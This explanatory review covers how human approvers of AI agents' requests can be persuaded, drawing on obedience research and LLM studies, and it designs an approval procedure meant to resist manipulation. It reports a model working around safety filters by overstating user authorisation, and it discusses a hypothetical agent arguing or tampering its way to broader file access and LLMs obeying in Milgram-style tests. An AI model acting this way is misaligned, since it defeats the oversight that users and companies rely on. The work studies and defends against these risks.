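Developers publish some test results in *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports on a test of how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign. It scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to reveal differences between strong models, and because its targets were simulated. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the model can manipulate real people at that level.

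Anthropic also found that in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The company says the model was trying to finish the user's task. A false report that the user has already agreed could mislead a gatekeeper, though these cases weren't persuasion tests.

Google DeepMind tests AI manipulation on human participants. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues grew out of the tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its threshold for dangerous manipulation as exploratory.

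In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how well models persuade other models and found that recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. Such tests may understate the danger to people. When Wachowiak and colleagues ran their four scenarios with simulated participants, the manipulating model was about as successful as it had been with people in hiring, investment and the board pitch. Overall, the simulated participants were harder to manipulate than people, so most of that gap must have come from file access, the scenario most like approving an agent's request.

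These tests also address a somewhat different threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, where someone uses a model to manipulate other people, and Anthropic's influence-campaign test has a similar purpose. In the tests described here, no model tries to get an approval from the person assigned to check its work.

### Who took part

Nearly all the participants were paid volunteers or students. Wachowiak and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website for paid research, and their average age was under 30. They weren't guarding their own files, and nobody would lose a job over choosing the wrong candidate. Akbulut and colleagues put only a few dollars at stake for each participant. Holbrook and colleagues tried to make their task feel serious by showing people images of civilians and the aftermath of a drone strike. They recommend repeating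 the experiment with soldiers, police officers or medical staff.

Trained overseers might not do better. They would have more to lose from a bad approval and might know which requests are unusual, but half of the professional teams in the simulated resuscitations gave the wrong drug treatment. Overseers also work with the same agent for months and usually see it get things right, which could make them trust it more than a stranger would after ten messages.

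The recruitment method may have raised compliance. Wachowiak and colleagues accepted only people with a 100% approval rate on Prolific, meaning that researchers had approved all their earlier work. Such people are probably careful, and they may also be unusually willing to do what they think is expected of them in a study, including when the request comes from the AI model.

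## Requiring a second approver, human or machine

In most of the experiments so far, one person's decision was enough for the request to succeed. A company can instead require a *second approver*, another person or system that must independently agree before an action goes ahead. For example, after the employee clicks "allow", a colleague in IT might also have to approve access to the home directory. Either of them can then block the request without persuading the other, whereas the dissenters in Milgram's laboratory made a difference only if the participant followed them.

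### A two-person rule in EU law

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act has a rule like this for one narrow kind of decision, remote biometric identification (the current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*). Remote biometric identification systems recognise people by comparing biometric data, such as faces, with a database, typically at a distance and without those people's active involvement. *Recital 17*, in the Act's preamble, excludes biometric verification systems, which only confirm that someone is who they claim to be (text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy).

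An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For instance, a stadium couldn't turn a visitor away as a banned fan just because one guard confirmed the match. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could be large.

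Organisations do not have to follow the rule until 2 December 2027. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments published on 24 July delayed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The rule is less strict than it may seem. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 73*, one of the two people can be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries can be a sufficient record of their checks. Neither the article nor the recital forbids the second person from looking at the first person's decision before making their own. The lawmakers were worried about incorrect matches, not about a system that argues for its own output. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it doesn't mention manipulation.

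### Double-checking medication

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs before giving them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, distinguishes independent checks, in which the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, from "primed" ones. In a primed check, the first nurse might hold up the syringe and say, "That's 5 ml, isn't it?", but the paperwork can look the same as for an independent check.

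Nurses also skip the check. The review lists reasons including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, no available second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. Most offices have all of these problems except perhaps crowded rooms. If a coding agent needs two approvals ten times a day, the employee will soon have trouble finding a colleague who still reads the requests.

In a 2025 hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the double-check had seven items, and the median participant did one of them. Forty-eight percent checked the dose, but fewer than 30% did any other single item. Only 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record.

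*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review didn't define independent checking or investigate whether staff had done it. So the result may mean only that a second signature adds little, and independent checks could still work well.

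The same article does report that double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of missed doses. Staff missed doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions. But unless second checks are assigned at random, such a difference could also arise because staff double-check more when they have more time.

### Checking less because someone else will check

A second check can also change how carefully people work. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, looked for it in two experiments with a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each, about 20 people searched images for rare targets alone, and about 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other.

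In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and neither showed signs of loafing. Pairs covered more of the images and found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the marks and spent significantly less time searching than the first did, but pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

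These results favour hiding the first decision from the second approver. But Cymek planned the sample sizes to detect large differences between groups, so the first experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of loafing.

Earlier studies that Cymek reviews give a similar picture for people who check one after the other, and a worse one for people who share a task at the same time:

- In simulated chemical plants, people monitoring an automated system in pairs each checked it less than people working alone. In one of these studies, the two together did not check significantly more of the system's decisions than one person did.
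- In two aviation studies, pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals.
- In a document-checking study, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable. This didn't happen when the first reader was less reliable.
- In a quality-control task, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less, while those who couldn't see any ratings showed no loafing. Pairs found more defects than individuals either way.

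The document-checking result is awkward for an employer, because the person with the best record is the obvious choice to approve requests first but may also be the one whose approvals a colleague stops checking.

Approvals differ from these tasks in two ways. An inspector who sees a mark on an image knows where to look, but a colleague who sees "approved by Anna" learns only that Anna found nothing wrong, not what she examined. Also, nobody was trying to talk the inspectors out of what they had seen, as a manipulative AI may do with an approver.

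### The arithmetic of two approvers

Cymek also shows how much a second checker adds in the ideal case, where the two people's misses are independent. If each person finds 70% of the targets, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them, so the pair finds 91%.

For approvals, this calculation needs a correction, because a request that persuades one person may well persuade the other. Let *p* be the chance that each approver complies with a bad request. Let *r* be the correlation between their decisions, where 0 means that one decision is no guide to the other and 1 means that the two always decide alike. The chance that both comply is then:

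p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first part, p², is the chance that both approvers say yes if their decisions are independent. The second part, the covariance, is the extra chance that both say yes because they tend to agree. If r is 1, the total is p, so the second approver adds nothing.

The 65.4% and 30.4% in the table are participants' compliance rates in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, the first without an advisory model and the second with one. The 5% is an invented rate for a very careful approver.

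| Chance that one approver complies | r | If the first complies, chance that the second does | Chance that both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.4% | 0 | 65.4% | 43% |
| 65.4% | 0.5 | 83% | 54% |
| 30.4% | 0 | 30.4% | 9% |
| 30.4% | 0.5 | 65% | 20% |
| 5% | 0 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 52.5% | 2.6% |

This is only an illustration, because the participants decided alone, nobody has measured r for people approving an AI's requests, and 0.5 is a convenient value. A few conclusions still follow from it.

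One person with an advisory model (30.4%) would do better than two people without one (43%), even if the two decided independently. A company that can afford only a second approver or an advisory model might therefore start with the model, provided it works as well with real staff.

Correlation between approvers increases successful requests by a larger proportion when the approvers are more careful. If two approvers each let through 65.4% of requests, raising r from 0 to 0.5 increases successful requests by about a quarter. If each lets through 5%, the same change increases them tenfold. Over ten independent attempts by an agent, two 5% approvers would let at least one request through about 2.5% of the time with r at 0 and about 23% of the time with r at 0.5. A single 5% approver would do so about 40% of the time.

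The formula assumes that people are as careful in pairs as they are alone, and Cymek's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that. If knowing about a colleague makes each approver less careful, so that they comply 55% of the time instead of 30.4%, the pair does no better than one person deciding alone, even if their decisions are independent. If r is 0.5, a rise to 43% is enough to cancel the benefit of a second approver.

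Adding a second approver also blocks more honest requests, because either approver can refuse. If each wrongly refuses one honest request in ten, independently of the other, 19% of honest requests fail. If their decisions are correlated at r = 0.5, the figure is 14.5%, so correlation reduces wrongful refusals as well as protection.

### Why two approvers make the same mistake

The most obvious source of correlation is the conversation. An IT colleague who reads the whole exchange between the employee and the coding agent sees the same plausible story about the missing template. If the agent can also write to the colleague, it can reuse whichever argument worked on the employee.

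Giving the colleague a summary instead may not help. An employee who has just accepted the agent's explanation will probably repeat it ("it needs the home directory because a template is in there") and leave out the salary spreadsheet because they have forgotten it. The colleague may then reason well, but from the same incomplete facts.

Seeing the first decision may also influence the second approver. The colleague may take it as evidence that someone has already looked into the request, or may not want to contradict the employee who made it. Interview studies that Cymek cites mention both reduced effort and deference to authority among staff who double-check medication. A junior colleague whose manager has already approved would face pressure to defer similar to that on the nurses in Hofling's study, but from someone they see regularly.

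Keeping the two apart removes some of this correlation but not all of it, because some requests are more convincing than others. Suppose half of an agent's bad requests would each persuade 10% of people, and the other half would each persuade 60%. Two colleagues who never communicate would both comply with 1% of the weak requests and 36% of the strong ones, which averages 18.5%. If their decisions were uncorrelated, both would comply only about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35, since the average request persuades 35% of people). In the formula, the 18.5% rate corresponds to an r of about 0.27. The UC San Diego phishing emails, with click rates from 1.8% to 30.8%, suggest that differences of this size between requests are realistic.

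This remaining correlation shrinks only if the second approver knows or looks at something different from the first. A colleague who can open the home directory and see what is in it, or someone whose own contract is among the files, has information that doesn't depend on the agent's argument.

### A model as the second approver

A second approver could also be a language model. A model can read every request in full at any hour, and it doesn't have to keep working alongside an employee whose request it refused. If even the fairly weak advisory model that Wachowiak and colleagues tested had been given a veto, it would have stopped every request it warned about, including the honest ones it wrongly flagged.

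A human and a model may also have different weaknesses, which would lower the correlation between their errors. For example, an employee might give in because the launch is tomorrow, but that deadline wouldn't put the same pressure on a model. However, if the checker is a copy of the agent or had similar training, it may accept the same bad argument. Malicious text on a web page that has hijacked the agent could also hijack a checker that reads it.

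Models respond to social pressure too. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found across 126,000 conversations that standard persuasion techniques raised three reasoning models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Two groups have also put language models in the position of Milgram's teacher.

### Language models at the shock generator

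Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes one of these tests in a CTech interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. The researchers gave the teacher's role to AI agents based on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi, without telling them it was a simulation. If a model refused because it was an AI, they told it to imagine being human. In 79% of 80 runs, the model continued to 450 volts. Afterwards, the models rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones.

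With 80 runs, the 95% interval is about 68% to 87%, but the rate for any one model could be far outside it. If each of the four models had 20 runs, three could have always continued while the fourth stopped 17 times, and the overall rate would still be 79%. A company choosing a model as a checker would then want the fourth.

The instruction to imagine being human makes the result harder to interpret. It gave the model another chance to comply after some refusals, and it asked the model to act out a person in a famous experiment. Language models have probably been trained on many accounts of what Milgram's participants did. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2022) raised this concern about an earlier simulation, in which 75 of 100 simulated participants went to the end. A model that continues to 450 volts might be yielding to the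 experimenter, or it might be repeating the outcome those accounts describe. But a manipulative agent could also tell a checker to play a role, so a model that gives way to this instruction does have a weakness.

The other 2026 test covered 11 models with publicly available weights and used 12 buttons in place of Milgram's 30 switches. A simple program played the experimenter and, when the model refused, urged it up to five times to continue. Each model had 240 runs, 30 in each of eight versions of the test. Of the 2,640 runs, 800 (30%) reached the last button.

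The models varied widely around that average. Kimi-K2.5 never pressed the last button, and four other models pressed it in fewer than 5% of their runs. Three models pressed it in more than 75% of theirs, including LFM2-24B, which pressed it in 230 of 240. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because one of the models below 5% was a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters.

Two of the changes between versions are relevant to a checker:

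- In half the runs, the researchers deleted the model's earlier comments from its record of the conversation and left only whether it had pressed or refused. The last button came up in 36% of these runs, compared with 25% when the comments stayed. Developers often shorten an agent's record in a similar way to save money, and this could remove the doubts that would have led to a refusal.
- In half the runs, the program pressed every other button in the model's name. These runs reached the end 35% of the time, compared with 26% otherwise. A record of past compliance may have made the models more compliant, much as the small-steps explanation holds for people. But they also had only half as many chances to refuse, which could account for the difference by itself.

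In both tests, the models carried out the harmful act themselves, on the orders of an experimenter who kept answering their objections. A company can instead have a second approver judge a single request from someone else against written rules, without letting the requester reply. The 79% and 30% figures don't predict how often such an approver would accept bad requests. Kimi-K2.5's perfect record also doesn't prove that it would be a good approver, since a model can refuse to shock someone and still miss the problem with a request for the home directory.

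The tests show that a model's moral judgement poorly predicts what it will do under pressure, as do results from other models. A company would have to test the particular model it plans to use, with the kind of request that model will have to refuse.

The test of 11 models also exposed a fault in the surrounding software. Each answer had to start with the line "PRESSED" or "REFUSE". Some models, especially the two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, often didn't follow this format, and in many of these cases they were apparently trying to refuse. The program discarded those answers and asked again, and the model sometimes complied on the next try. An approval system with the same flaw could discard a checker's refusals and keep asking until it got an approval.

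## What the cases share and how far they apply to overseers of AI

A finding that turns up in several settings is more likely to hold for people overseeing AI than one from a single laboratory. The table shows how nine features of a situation affected compliance in the five groups of studies. "Lowered" means people complied less when the feature was present. "No clear effect" covers results too uncertain to show whether the feature mattered and differences that could easily have had another cause. "Not tested" means none of the studies covered so far compared people with and without the feature.

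| Feature | Milgram's conditions | Later obedience experiments | Nurses and other clinicians | Social-engineering tests | Experiments with language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dissent | Lowered | Lowered with two peers, no clear effect with one | No clear effect | Not tested | Lowered (private adviser) |
| Access to colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | No clear effect | Not tested | Not tested |
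| Knowledge of the subject | Not tested | Not tested | No clear effect | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Remote requester | Lowered | Lowered | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Closeness to the person harmed | Lowered | Lowered | No clear effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| Small steps | Not tested | No clear effect | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Felt responsibility | Not tested | Lowered by legal liability, no clear effect of teaching | No clear effect | Not tested | Not tested |
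| Urgency | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Having to confront someone in order to refuse | No clear effect | No clear effect | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Of the 45 entries, 27 are "not tested", including eight in the column on language models. None is "raised". The features that supposedly push people towards approval (small steps, urgency and the dread of a confrontation) are among those with the weakest evidence. For example, urgent phishing emails caught more people than the others, but they also differed in ways besides urgency.

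### Findings that recur, and findings from one small group

The effects of distance have the broadest support within obedience research. Milgram ran his conditions at different times, and his experimenter's behaviour drifted, so other changes could have contributed to his results. In 2024, Dolinski and Grzyb avoided this problem by testing four seating arrangements in one experiment, with 40 people in each and a stop at the tenth switch. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) gives the totals:

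| | In the participant's room | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 69 of 80 obeyed (86%) | 59 of 80 obeyed (74%) |
| Learner | 57 of 80 obeyed (71%) | 70 of 80 obeyed (88%) |

The learner's presence lowered obedience by about 16 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 29), and the experimenter's absence lowered it by 12.5 points (interval just above zero to 25). The first row adds up to 128 obedient people and the second to 127, though both rows describe the same 160 participants, so at least one count is wrong. An error of one person could make the experimenter's effect statistically insignificant.

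The totals also show that obedience barely differed when both distances changed together, from all three people in one room to all three in separate rooms. The 69 people who obeyed with the experimenter present came from the same-room group and a group with the learner behind a wall. The 70 who obeyed with the learner elsewhere came from the separate-rooms group and that same behind-a-wall group. Since the two totals share a group, the number who obeyed in the same-room and separate-rooms groups must differ by one. (The other two totals give a difference of two.) With groups of 40, however, a true difference of about 15 percentage points could have gone undetected.

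Someone overseeing a coding agent is in the "everyone apart" position. The agent is text in a window, which should make it easier to refuse, but the colleagues whose salaries are in the spreadsheet are also out of sight, which should make it easier to comply. On this evidence, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

Dissent by two peers also lowered obedience in both Milgram's laboratory and the Utrecht experiment with the job applicant. Several other well-known findings each rest on one small group. Only 20 people faced experimenters who disagreed with each other, and only 20 had a friend or relative in the chair. The case for letting people consult colleagues depends almost entirely on 18 nurses who could do so, but who also knew the drug and the doctor's name.

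### The doctor on the telephone

Milgram's experimenter lost much of his power when he left the room, but Hofling's caller got 21 of 22 nurses to comply by telephone. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Hofling never compared a doctor on the telephone with one on the ward. We therefore can't tell from his study how distance affected compliance, though a doctor on the ward could have persuaded at most one more nurse.

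One likely reason people obeyed a stranger on the telephone so often is that nobody objected. Milgram's participants heard a man demanding to be let out, whereas the patient, Mr Jones, knew nothing about the order and made no protest. Although distance weakens an authority, people may still obey it when the person at risk is silent.

The nurses also couldn't hide a refusal for long, because Dr Smith had said he would arrive in about ten minutes, whereas Milgram's participants could press the lowest switch and lie about it. But Simply Psychology describes a 1974 experiment by Bickman in which people obeyed a uniformed guard more than a civilian, whether or not the guard was watching. Bickman concluded that the guard's power probably came from his legitimacy. The nurses may likewise have complied because doctors on that ward normally gave orders by telephone.

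The evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. But an agent's request is more like the call to the ward than Milgram's telephone condition, because it arrives by the usual route and no one who might be harmed is there to object.

### One dissenter or two

The conflicting results on dissent are harder to reconcile. Two defiant peers cut obedience to 10% in Milgram's laboratory, while one made no clear difference in Burger's. The number of dissenters may not explain the difference, because a single objector has been effective elsewhere. When one of Milgram's two experimenters called for a stop, most participants stopped. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, a single advisory model cut the manipulating model's success by more than half.

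Both objections came when the participant had a concrete reason to refuse, which fits the idea that Burger's dissenter quit too early to have much influence.

But the three experiments differ in many other ways, so the conflict remains unresolved. The second experimenter had rank, and participants knew that the advisory model was there to warn them. Wachowiak and colleagues don't know whether people responded to the model's presence, to being alerted or to its advice.

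### Why overseers may do better

Milgram's participants had come to help with an experiment, and the experimenter wanted them to continue. An overseer's employer wants bad requests refused, so authority is on the side of refusal. Milgram tried something similar in condition 10, where the experimenter said to stop and the learner urged the participant to go on. According to the data sheets that Haslam and colleagues used in *Meta-Milgram*, none of the 20 participants continued to 450 volts.

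However, that experimenter was in the room and spoke at the time. Hofling's nurses had only a standing rule against telephone orders, and they ignored it. An employer's instruction to refuse may have little effect if it is only written in a handbook when the agent is trying to persuade the overseer on screen.

Another little-known condition, condition 11, is the closest to an approval decision. The participant and two accomplices, all acting as teachers, each proposed a shock level, and the learner received the lowest of the three. The accomplices bid first and always proposed an increase, so the shocks could go up only if the participant agreed.

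Seven of the 40 participants (17.5%, 95% interval 7% to 33%) allowed the shocks to reach 450 volts. That is far below the baseline of 62.5%, though some of the other 33 may have let the level climb a long way before stopping it. When participants chose the level without peers pushing for more, one of 40 reached 450 volts. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as seven versus one about 6% of the time, so peer pressure probably had some effect. The result is encouraging for people who have a real veto and no superior dictating how they use it. But the accomplices only suggested shock levels, whereas a persuasive agent would also give reasons.

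Overseers also don't owe the model deference. A review of interviews and similar studies covering 504 healthcare workers, described by Simply Psychology, found that hierarchy discouraged staff from speaking up about safety. Dolinski and Grzyb add that Milgram's participants may not have wanted to let down an experimenter who had paid them and put time into the study. An agent hasn't paid anybody and has no career that a refusal could harm. This advantage could disappear if the employee's manager is waiting for the website, because refusing the agent would then disappoint the manager.

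Finally, companies can train overseers, whereas Milgram did not train his participants. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, telling the simulated people to be sceptical protected them about as well as some of the advisory models did, though less well than the best ones. But language models follow such instructions more reliably than people do. In the largest and most careful tests on real employees, the benefit of training was small or short-lived.

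### Why a model may be harder to refuse

Milgram's experimenter had very little to say. When Haslam and colleagues restaged the experiment with actors in *Shock Treatment*, the experimenter told one actor that it was absolutely essential to continue. The actor asked, "Essential to what?" The experimenter had no answer and then told him he had no choice, and the actor refused. A language model would have answered the actor's question. It could describe a missing template, quote the error message and offer to delete its copy of the files afterwards, and some of what it said might be true.

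A model can also keep trying, with the same person or with others. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, the model's success rate ranged from 24.5% to 50% depending on the personality the researchers gave the target. An agent that can ask several colleagues in turn could exploit such differences without knowing anyone's personality.

Milgram's participants most often refused when the learner first demanded to be released. Overseers approving an AI agent's actions also have no comparable signal. When an agent opens a home directory, no one protests, and any harm may be discovered months later or never.

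Perhaps the greatest difference is that the AI agent is usually right. An employee who has approved two hundred sensible requests has good reason to expect the next one to be sensible too, and reading it closely will seem like a waste of time. In Anthropic's test, few people stopped a plainly dangerous command, although nobody argued for it. Failures of attention like this could easily outnumber cases where a model persuades somebody.

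The recordings of Milgram's sessions show that people can keep performing the last step of a procedure while neglecting the rest. Petrova reports that the experimenter rarely corrected obedient participants who skipped or spoiled the steps other than pressing the lever, and that these participants did not resume the full procedure when the learner fell silent. An employee clicking through prompts is more likely to be bored than distressed, but in both cases a record of lever presses or clicks would look like perfect performance.

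### Obeying and being convinced

Most of the older studies are about people who did something they would rather have refused. An employee whom the agent has convinced sees no reason to refuse, so remedies for obedience may not help. In the beetle experiment, compliance fell sharply when the experimenter reminded people that the decision was theirs. The same reminder would probably do little for an employee who believes that the template is outside the project folder, because that employee already feels free to decide.

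Better information, such as learning that the template was in the project folder all along, should by contrast change the mind of an employee who had believed the agent. But it would not have helped the Utrecht participants, most of whom already thought their orders were unfair.

Many real cases fall between persuasion and compliance against one's own judgement. Eleven of Hofling's nurses saw that the dose was too high and had heard no argument for it, but they weren't acting against their own judgement, because they assumed the doctor had a reason.

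People's responses to blunt orders suggest that persuasion by an AI agent is a greater danger than orders from it. In *Shock Treatment*, nine of the ten actors who heard "you have no other choice" stopped at once, though they had already resisted milder urging. An agent with no rank also has little reason to give orders, and it has many chances to argue its case.

Researchers could distinguish the two by asking overseers, immediately after they approve a request, whether they thought it was justified. The question would have to come before overseers learn that the request was planted, because after that they might try to explain away their mistake.

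### Predictions about overseers

The predictions below are for working overseers who receive a planted bad request during ordinary work. Each test would randomly assign overseers to versions that differ only in the feature named. The confidence ratings are judgements about the direction of the effect. Nobody can predict its size from these studies, because it depends so much on the request. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, the manipulating model succeeded less than 10% of the time in some combinations of scenario and models and more than 90% in others.

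| Feature | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open dissent | Overseers approve less often if someone objects to that request, with a reason, while they are deciding. | Fairly high. Objections worked in Milgram's laboratory, in Utrecht and in a test with a language model. |
| Closeness to the person harmed | They approve less often if the prompt names the people whose files are at risk. | Moderate. Physical closeness lowered obedience in two laboratories, but a name on a screen is much weaker. |
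| Remote requester | They approve more often if a colleague brings the agent's request in person than if the same words appear in a window. | Moderate. Three teams found that obedience fell when the experimenter was absent. |
| Felt responsibility | They approve less often if they must answer for the damage, and they also refuse more harmless requests. | Low to moderate. The best evidence is one team's result with legal liability. |
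| Knowledge and colleagues | They approve less often if they know what is in the directory and can ask someone about the request. | Moderate for both together, low for either alone. |
| Small steps | They approve more often if the bad request follows many harmless ones. | Moderate, but the cause could be growing trust and not commitment to earlier decisions. |
| Urgency | They approve more often if the agent gives a believable deadline. | Low to moderate. No study isolated it. |
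| Confrontation | They approve less often if they can refuse without hearing the agent's reply. | Moderate, but mainly because this also cuts off the agent's arguments. |

The last prediction could come true even if the theory behind it is wrong. Silencing the agent after a refusal might lower approvals because it removes an argument people dread, or because it withholds a reply that would have convinced them. Researchers could find out which by having another group read the agent's reply after refusing, without being able or expected to answer it. If this group changed their decisions as often as people in a live conversation, the agent's reasons would explain the approvals, and sparing overseers the confrontation would not protect them.

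The prediction about a remote requester is the most likely to fail. It assumes that a person's presence adds pressure, as it did in Milgram's laboratory, but the overseer might also be able to question a colleague who brings the request. In Holbrook's drone experiment, people changed their answers almost as often for a text box as for an animated humanoid. If overseers respond to the agent's apparent competence, it may hardly matter who delivers the message.

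## Designing and testing an approval procedure that withstands persuasion

Employees are already approving agents' requests, so companies have to act before those experiments are done. They can design the approval step to give an agent few chances to persuade anyone, and then test it on their own staff.

Take the coding agent that wants the employee's whole home directory. A cautious company might handle the request like this:

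1. Before the project starts, the company writes down when an agent may read files outside its project folder. The agent must name the file, the file must hold no personal data, and access must end with the task.
2. The agent fills in a form with the file's location, what it wants to do with the file and for how long. It can't discuss the request with the employee.
3. The employee compares the form with the criteria and records a provisional answer. Only then does the form show the agent's reason, in one sentence.
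4. The employee checks the facts behind that reason somewhere the agent can't alter.
5. If the agent calls the request urgent, or asks for much more than it already has, nobody can approve it for an hour.
6. A colleague who hasn't seen the agent's reason looks at the form and the files, and can stop the approval.
7. The employee approves under their own name. If nobody approves by the end of the day, the request lapses, and the agent learns only that it has no access.

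The request for the home directory fails at step 3 because it doesn't name a file, so the employee never has to decide whether the story about the missing template is true. If the agent then requests one named template, the later steps apply.

This combination is a proposal, and the evidence concerns its parts. Some parts have several experiments behind them, and others have almost none.

### Criteria and a form

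An employee who decides what is acceptable while reading the agent's request can end up adopting the agent's standard. Criteria written beforehand prevent that, and they also help someone who is unsure whether there is a problem at all. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reports that uncertainty about the issue was among the hurdles to speaking up that anaesthesiologists in a Boston simulation study mentioned most often. A set formula for speaking up was among the aids they mentioned most often.

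In the nearest experiment on criteria, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for default judgments (rulings against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit) one legal requirement at a time. Those who had an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some, which is a better result than many studies of AI advice report. But the people without the assistant checked the same requirements, so the comparison measures the effect of the AI's help, not of the criteria.

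Hofling's nurses also had a clear rule and ignored it, so the company's software should enforce every criterion it can check. If the form doesn't name a file, the employee shouldn't see an "allow" button. But criteria written in advance will block some sensible requests that nobody foresaw. An employee who thinks a rule is wrong can ask its owner to change it, but not while the agent's request is pending.

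Because an agent could ask for forty acceptable files one at a time, the form should also list everything it can already read.

The procedure uses a form because in a conversation the agent could answer each of the overseer's doubts. That may be why talking with a model persuaded more people than reading cards did in Akbulut's finance test. The health test did not clearly show the same difference. A form with a large free-text box would bring back much of the problem, since the agent could write a long argument in it.

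The drawback is that an honest agent can't explain an unusual need. Often this won't matter, because the employee can copy the one template into the project folder instead of granting access.

### Answering before reading the agent's reason

Several experiments have tested whether people accept fewer of a machine's mistakes if they think about the problem before seeing its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but about a quarter of the time it proposed replacing the wrong ingredient.

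Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they saw it only if they clicked a button. A further group had no AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, the results were:

| | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
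| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three thinking designs | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | – |

The three thinking designs helped, but people who never saw the wrong suggestion did much better. This favours hiding the agent's reason until the employee has looked at the request, and never showing it if the request fails the criteria. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

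Those participants were online workers choosing ingredients. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists on a task from their own job, looking for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it.

When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its conclusions from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. The difference was small, as were the groups, and it was significant only at the lenient threshold the researchers had chosen. It also came almost entirely from less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists examined those carefully regardless of the AI's conclusion. If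 employees are equally careful with obviously dangerous requests, answering first will matter most for requests that look routine.

Answering first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed.

This seems to contradict Holbrook's drone experiments, in which participants also answered first but changed their answer more than half the time when the robot disagreed. The most likely explanation is that the radiologists could still see the X-ray, while Holbrook's participants had seen each image for less than a second and had to rely on memory. The radiologists were also experts, and no experiment has varied expertise and access to the image separately. Even so, a company can easily keep the requested folder's contents on the screen while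 the employee reads the agent's reason.

Holding to a first answer is a disadvantage when the machine is right. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier studies in which experts who decided first made less use of AI advice even though it was more accurate than they were. In Fogliato's study, when radiologists saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had answered first wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who had seen the AI's conclusions from the start. They may have felt less need to ask because they had already committed themselves. A procedure that has employees answer first therefore shouldn't let them decide whether to consult anyone.

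### Checking the facts and taking time

The agent says that a template is outside the project folder. To check this, the employee has to look at a backup or a change history that the agent can't edit. If the employee asked the agent to list the folder's contents, the list would come from the party whose claim is in doubt. Opening the folder directly isn't enough either, because the agent can already change files there. It could move the template out and then truthfully report that it is missing.

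There is still no direct evidence for separate-channel checks, but Buçinca's study offers indirect support. Participants without AI, who worked from the picture alone, were right far more often than those who also had the AI's misreading of it. Each check takes a few minutes and needs someone who can read a change history, which not every employee can.

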